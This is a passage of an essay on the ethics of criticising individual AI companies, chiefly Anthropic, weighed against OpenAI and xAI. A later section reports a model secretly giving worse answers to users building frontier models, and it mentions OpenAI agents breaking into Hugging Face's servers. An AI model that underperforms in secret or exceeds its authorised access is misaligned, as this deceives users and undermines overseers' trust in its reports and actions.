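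Philosophers disagree about whether someone can share responsibility for a harm without making any difference to it. Pauer-Studer (2018) discusses Christopher Kutz's principle that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it, whatever difference they make. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues that no one can take part in a wrong without making a difference to it. This disagreement matters less for Anthropic, because the company very likely makes some difference to how fast the field moves. The harder question is whether it does enough good to make up for this.

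### The race to the top

Anthropic's own justification is that a careful company at the frontier improves the others. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, sets out most of the steps, although the argument also needs the fourth premise below:

1. If careful companies leave the frontier, less careful ones will set it.
2. A company at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers and has more credibility with governments.
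3. Rivals see that its safety practices work and copy them.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm the company causes by making the field move faster.
5. Anthropic should therefore stay at the frontier, and critics shouldn't push it to leave.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In a forum debate about Anthropic, one commenter asked what someone there should do if they put the chance of human extinction at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI first, and 30% if another company does. Suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first. Taking part then lowers the average risk from 30% to 25%, but does more harm than good if it also speeds everyone up enough to add more than five percentage points. With a one in five chance of being first, the limit is three points. Any improvement in rivals' behaviour would raise these limits. Another commenter expected rivals to go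 on to build equally dangerous systems even if Anthropic was first, which would lower them.

Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to settle the matter. But the calculation shows that a defender of Anthropic can't just compare it with a worse company, because Anthropic competes alongside that company instead of replacing it.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* raises a different objection, the "adoption problem". Customers complain when a model is unreliable, so a developer that sees a rival fix the problem will hurry to fix it too. This kind of pressure makes companies safer, but it doesn't get every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough.

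How much it matters that one developer refuses a safety measure depends on the danger. If four of five developers adopt a good filter against misuse, a criminal can still use the fifth developer's model. Partial adoption helps more against accidents. If each of five companies has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and four of them adopt a practice that halves it, the chance of at least one accident falls from about 10% to about 6%.

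Anthropic itself has become less optimistic. In February 2026 it said that Google and OpenAI had adopted some of its policies, but that its wider hopes had not "panned out", according to *Anthropic's AI safety policy just changed for this reason* (2026). Defenders can still ask whether, without a safety-minded rival to OpenAI and Google, the British government's testers would have such close contact with AI companies, or anyone would have held back a model like Mythos Preview. One forum writer who raised similar questions said he was uncertain whether Anthropic had been good for the world overall, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

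### Unfair selection

Defenders also complain that critics have chosen the wrong company:

1. Several developers are less careful than Anthropic. For example, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F in the AI Safety Index.
2. Critics should spend most of their effort on the companies that behave worst.
3. People who worry about catastrophic risks spend more of their effort on Anthropic.
4. Their criticism of Anthropic is therefore unfair.

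The third premise is probably true of some internet forums but not of scrutiny in general. States are suing xAI over sexualised images and OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics also deny singling it out. One wrote that no company should build technology that could kill everyone, and that he wasn't calling for Anthropic to be censured much more than its rivals.

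The second premise leaves out the people a company made promises to. If someone invested in Anthropic, or turned down another job to work there, because they believed it wouldn't push the frontier, they have a complaint against Anthropic in particular, even though xAI's record is worse. Critics may also focus on Anthropic because they know its staff and expect them to listen, just as a regulator might start with a firm whose managers take advice.

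The argument does apply to careless comparisons. If people hear only about Anthropic's broken promises, they may conclude that its rivals are more trustworthy, and a customer or job applicant might choose a company that made no promises. A critic can avoid this by asking several companies the same question, or by saying that a criticism of one isn't a ranking. This takes little extra work, and critics who skip it mislead their readers.

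### Perverse incentives

The fourth argument is about what companies learn from criticism:

1. Critics can use only the evidence they can find.
2. Companies that disclose more give critics more evidence.
3. If criticism costs these companies enough, they will disclose less.
4. Outsiders will then find it harder to notice dangers at any company.
5. Critics should therefore go easier on companies that disclose their problems.

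The evidence from the index and the 2026 break-ins suggests that disclosure brings more detailed criticism, but not that it ruins a company's reputation. Still, the worry is reasonable. Suppose a company finds a failure that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering on their own, and admitting it would reduce the company's reputation by 1 unit. Hiding the failure then does less expected damage, unless being found out would reduce its reputation by more than 5 units. Critics who react as strongly to admissions as to cover-ups therefore give companies a reason to hide failures.

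But if critics went easier on every company that discloses its failures, a company could publish a dangerous test result, change nothing and still face milder criticism. Tit-for-tat avoids both problems because critics punish a company only for hiding a failure or refusing to fix it. Anthropic would then deserve some credit for announcing its break-ins, and a company that has announced none would have to explain how it looks for them.

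### Futility

The last argument says that criticising one company is a waste of effort:

1. A company that slows down alone will lose customers, staff and influence to its rivals.
2. The rivals will then make nearly as much progress, so the danger will hardly fall.
3. Only rules that bind all the companies can avoid this.
4. Critics have limited time.
5. They should therefore spend it campaigning for rules, not criticising one company.

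Many people on both sides accept the third premise, at least for large slowdowns. One forum commenter who challenged some organisers from the campaign group PauseAI found that they mainly wanted governments to make everyone slow down. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help build tools that could "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anthropic also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

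But companies influence which rules pass, so anyone who wants binding rules has good reason to examine their lobbying. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It objected to the early version of California's SB 1047 because the bill would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. It later supported SB 53, a less strict California bill.

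The dispute over New York's RAISE Act was sharper. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the bill might allow multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. He also objected to unclear definitions and thought the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short. The bill's sponsor replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs, that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that New York's financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks. Clark's point about definitions was a normal objection to a bill, but his claim about small companies was much weaker, and critics were right to challenge it. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline.

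The second premise is also too strong for many safety measures. Anthropic can protect its model weights, isolate its test environments and tell users the truth without waiting for OpenAI. A single company might also start larger measures that others then join. One forum commenter guessed that Anthropic would have about a 10% chance of arranging a meaningful slowdown with OpenAI and Google if it hired skilled negotiators and really tried. Another put the chance at 1–2% and pointed out that such a deal might break competition law. Even the lower figure might justify hiring a few negotiators, given what both commenters think is at stake.

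### Removing one competitor

Replaceability and futility both depend on what the other companies would do if one of them disappeared. One participant in a forum discussion thought that OpenAI forcibly taking over Anthropic would not make human extinction less likely, because he trusted OpenAI's leaders less than Anthropic's and the race with other companies would continue. But he thought it would help if Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over both, because that would remove two competitors and he believed Alphabet had better security and less commercial need to hurry.

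Someone replied that this treats a takeover as the final event. If ending the race requires two companies to drop out, then after losing one, only one more has to drop out. Another pointed out that each company in a race between three equals has a one in three chance of winning. With two companies, each has a one in two chance, so each gets 1.5 times as much benefit from making the winning system safe. The first person answered that a merged company would be larger and harder to stop than either original company.

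Gan's model of racing companies gives a rough idea of how much the number of competitors might matter. The table uses the share of computing power that each company puts into capability research in his main calculation, and starts with four companies that each have one unit of computing power. The last column adds the assumption that the remaining companies take over the missing companies' hardware and use the same share of it for capability research.

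| Companies in the race | Share each puts into capability research | Combined research if the hardware disappears | Combined research if the survivors get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 3.8 units | 3.8 units |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 units | 2.0 units |
| 2 | 11% | 0.2 units | 0.4 units |

In this model, the remaining companies slow down even if they take over the removed company's hardware. But if one of five companies were removed, the other four would still work at the model's maximum, so the total would hardly change if they took over its hardware. The result depends on how many companies are close enough to make the others hurry, and Gan chose his numbers for illustration.

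The model also leaves out a likely way for a survivor to speed up, which is to take over a departing rival's computing power. On Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly 1.7 times as many as OpenAI alone. If computing power were the only limit, a merged company could finish the same training run in about 40% less time. If Anthropic closed instead, the cloud companies that own most of its hardware would rent it to someone else. A voluntary pause might be better in this respect, because Anthropic could keep its chips and staff and use them for safety work.

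Closing xAI would end Grok's harms to the people in its images, but it could backfire by making the leading models arrive sooner. xAI has a great deal of computing power and has recently used it less effectively than its rivals would have. One commenter worried that a takeover would give that hardware to a more competent developer.

The closest real example in AI is the US government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which Axios says lasted nearly three weeks. That is too short to change a rival's plans for its next training run. Outside AI, the Canadian oil company Talisman left Sudan in 2003 after campaigners accused it of helping to fund the government's side in a civil war. An Indian state company that was less open to pressure from human rights groups bought its stake. But Talisman's stake was in one particular oil project, and somebody was bound to buy it. AI companies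 can expand without waiting for a rival to leave, so one company's departure would remove at least some of the total effort.

Removing Anthropic alone would probably slow the field a little, mainly by reducing the pressure on OpenAI and Google. It would also end Anthropic's safety research and its influence on rivals. People could reasonably welcome or fear its departure, depending on how large they think this influence is. Neither view implies that Anthropic should be exempt from criticism while it stays.

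### The case for criticising a company

It is easiest to hold a company to its own promises. Anthropic chose what to promise, and staff, investors and governments relied on it. The best-known dispute is over its old promise to pause training, which it weakened in February 2026, citing its competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presents this as part of a loosening of safeguards across the industry. Defenders can fairly say that Anthropic announced and explained the change and still has more detailed commitments than most rivals. But competitors were always likely to keep training, and the old promise was valuable largely because it seemed to apply even if they did. A critic can accept Anthropic's reasons and still conclude that its current promises deserve less trust.

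A company is also responsible for how much it speeds up the race. It can't control how strongly its rivals react, but it can often foresee that they will. Anthropic once kept Claude off the market partly because its leaders thought a release could spur rivals on. Some critics go further, arguing that nobody may race to build something that could cause human extinction, even if taking part seems slightly better than leaving the race to others. They compare this to the rule against killing one person to save two, which people shouldn't break whenever doing so seems to save more lives.

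Defenders reply that societies broadly agree on the rule against murder and everyone benefits from keeping it, whereas the other AI companies would keep racing without Anthropic. Critics answer that someone has to follow a moral rule before everyone agrees on it. This disagreement remains even when people agree on the facts about rivals, and it matters most to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is high, since an ordinary company that speeds up an ordinary technology breaks no such rule.

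Leading companies also set norms, and rivals can copy a weakened commitment as easily as a good one. Defenders who credit Anthropic for the good practices its rivals copy should also accept some criticism of the company for making bad practices respectable.

Criticism has also changed what companies do. In June 2026 developers discovered that Anthropic was secretly giving worse answers when people asked Fable 5 for help building frontier models. After a backlash, the company apologised and said it would send these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell users when it did, according to *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026). It kept the restriction, which it said would stop foreign adversaries from using its best model to catch up with the United States. According to the article, the restriction also protected Anthropic from rivals who might copy its model.

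This is good evidence that pressure on one company can work quickly, because the change came within days and addressed the concealment people complained about. It is weaker evidence that safety critics can slow a company down, because the complaints came largely from developers, who are potential customers, and Anthropic gave up little by being honest about the restriction.

In an earlier case, OpenAI and Anthropic had the same fault. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement itself. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from these terms. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements contained similar clauses, but the company did not address this publicly until July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote about them. Anthropic then said that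 it had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since June and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

If Anthropic's account is right, criticism of OpenAI had already led Anthropic to change its new agreements. But former employees who had signed the old ones didn't learn that they could speak until someone criticised Anthropic by name. General criticism of the industry might not have been enough.

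### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI could use the same five arguments, with different results. Replaceability is a poor excuse for releasing ChatGPT, which made Google hurry, but a better one for releasing a new model that Google or Anthropic could match within weeks. OpenAI can claim to have joined a race to the top by publishing a safety framework and agreeing to embedded evaluators. It can hardly claim that critics have singled out a harmless company, since its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its strongest argument is that criticism creates perverse incentives, because California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own reports. The futility argument is weaker, since OpenAI paused some of its training in September without a binding agreement.

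OpenAI's promises deserve the same attention as Anthropic's. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI could have kept this promise without any rival's agreement. The promise should have protected the team from commercial pressure, even if OpenAI had good commercial reasons to use the chips elsewhere.

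xAI has the weakest defence of the three. Other companies could replace most of what Grok does, but few of them would have let X users make millions of sexualised images of real people. xAI can't claim to lead a race to the top after removing the numerical limits from its safety framework, and it can't say that critics are ignoring worse companies when it is among the lowest-ranked. The perverse incentives argument also gives it little protection, since it discloses less than Anthropic or OpenAI. If outsiders criticise it less for catastrophic risks, that may be a reward for its silence. Futility might excuse xAI for refusing to stop training alone, but it could have limited Grok's image tool without any agreement from its rivals.

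### Blame, pressure and regulation

People often disagree about whom to criticise because they have different aims. Someone who wants to assign blame should ask what a company knew, intended and had promised. Parfit's 1988 draft describes two people who attempt similar murders, one of whom fails through good luck. In his view, that luck doesn't make either of them less deserving of punishment. By the same reasoning, a company that ran a badly isolated test but happened to cause no harm may deserve as much blame as one whose agents broke into a stranger's servers. Anyone who assigns blame only for known incidents will miss the lucky company. Blame ultimately belongs to individuals, as Parfit also argues, so it matters which managers made the decision.

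Critics who want a particular change should choose a company that can make it and is likely to listen. This might well be Anthropic, because its staff care about safety and its reputation helps it to recruit. Choosing it for this reason doesn't imply that it is the worst company. Critics should press it on something specific, such as when it will publish a test result or which unreleased models its staff use. If they only accuse Anthropic of racing, its managers have nothing in particular to do and can easily reply that OpenAI is racing too.

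Regulation should depend on what a company could do, not on its intentions or reputation. A rule that requires secure testing should cover careful companies as well as careless ones, since new managers could lower a careful company's standards. Inspectors have to start somewhere, so they can still begin with a company that has had an incident. But a legislator who writes a rule to punish OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident may leave out a developer with an equally weak test environment and a better record.

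These aims can conflict. Blaming a company harshly may make its managers less willing to talk to an evaluator who needs their help, while a friendly evaluator may be slow to call for a penalty. Regulators can use evidence from a company's critics without sharing the critics' judgement of its character. Someone could believe that Anthropic's founders acted in good faith, press the company to restore a firmer commitment to pause, and support a law that would make the same commitment binding on xAI.
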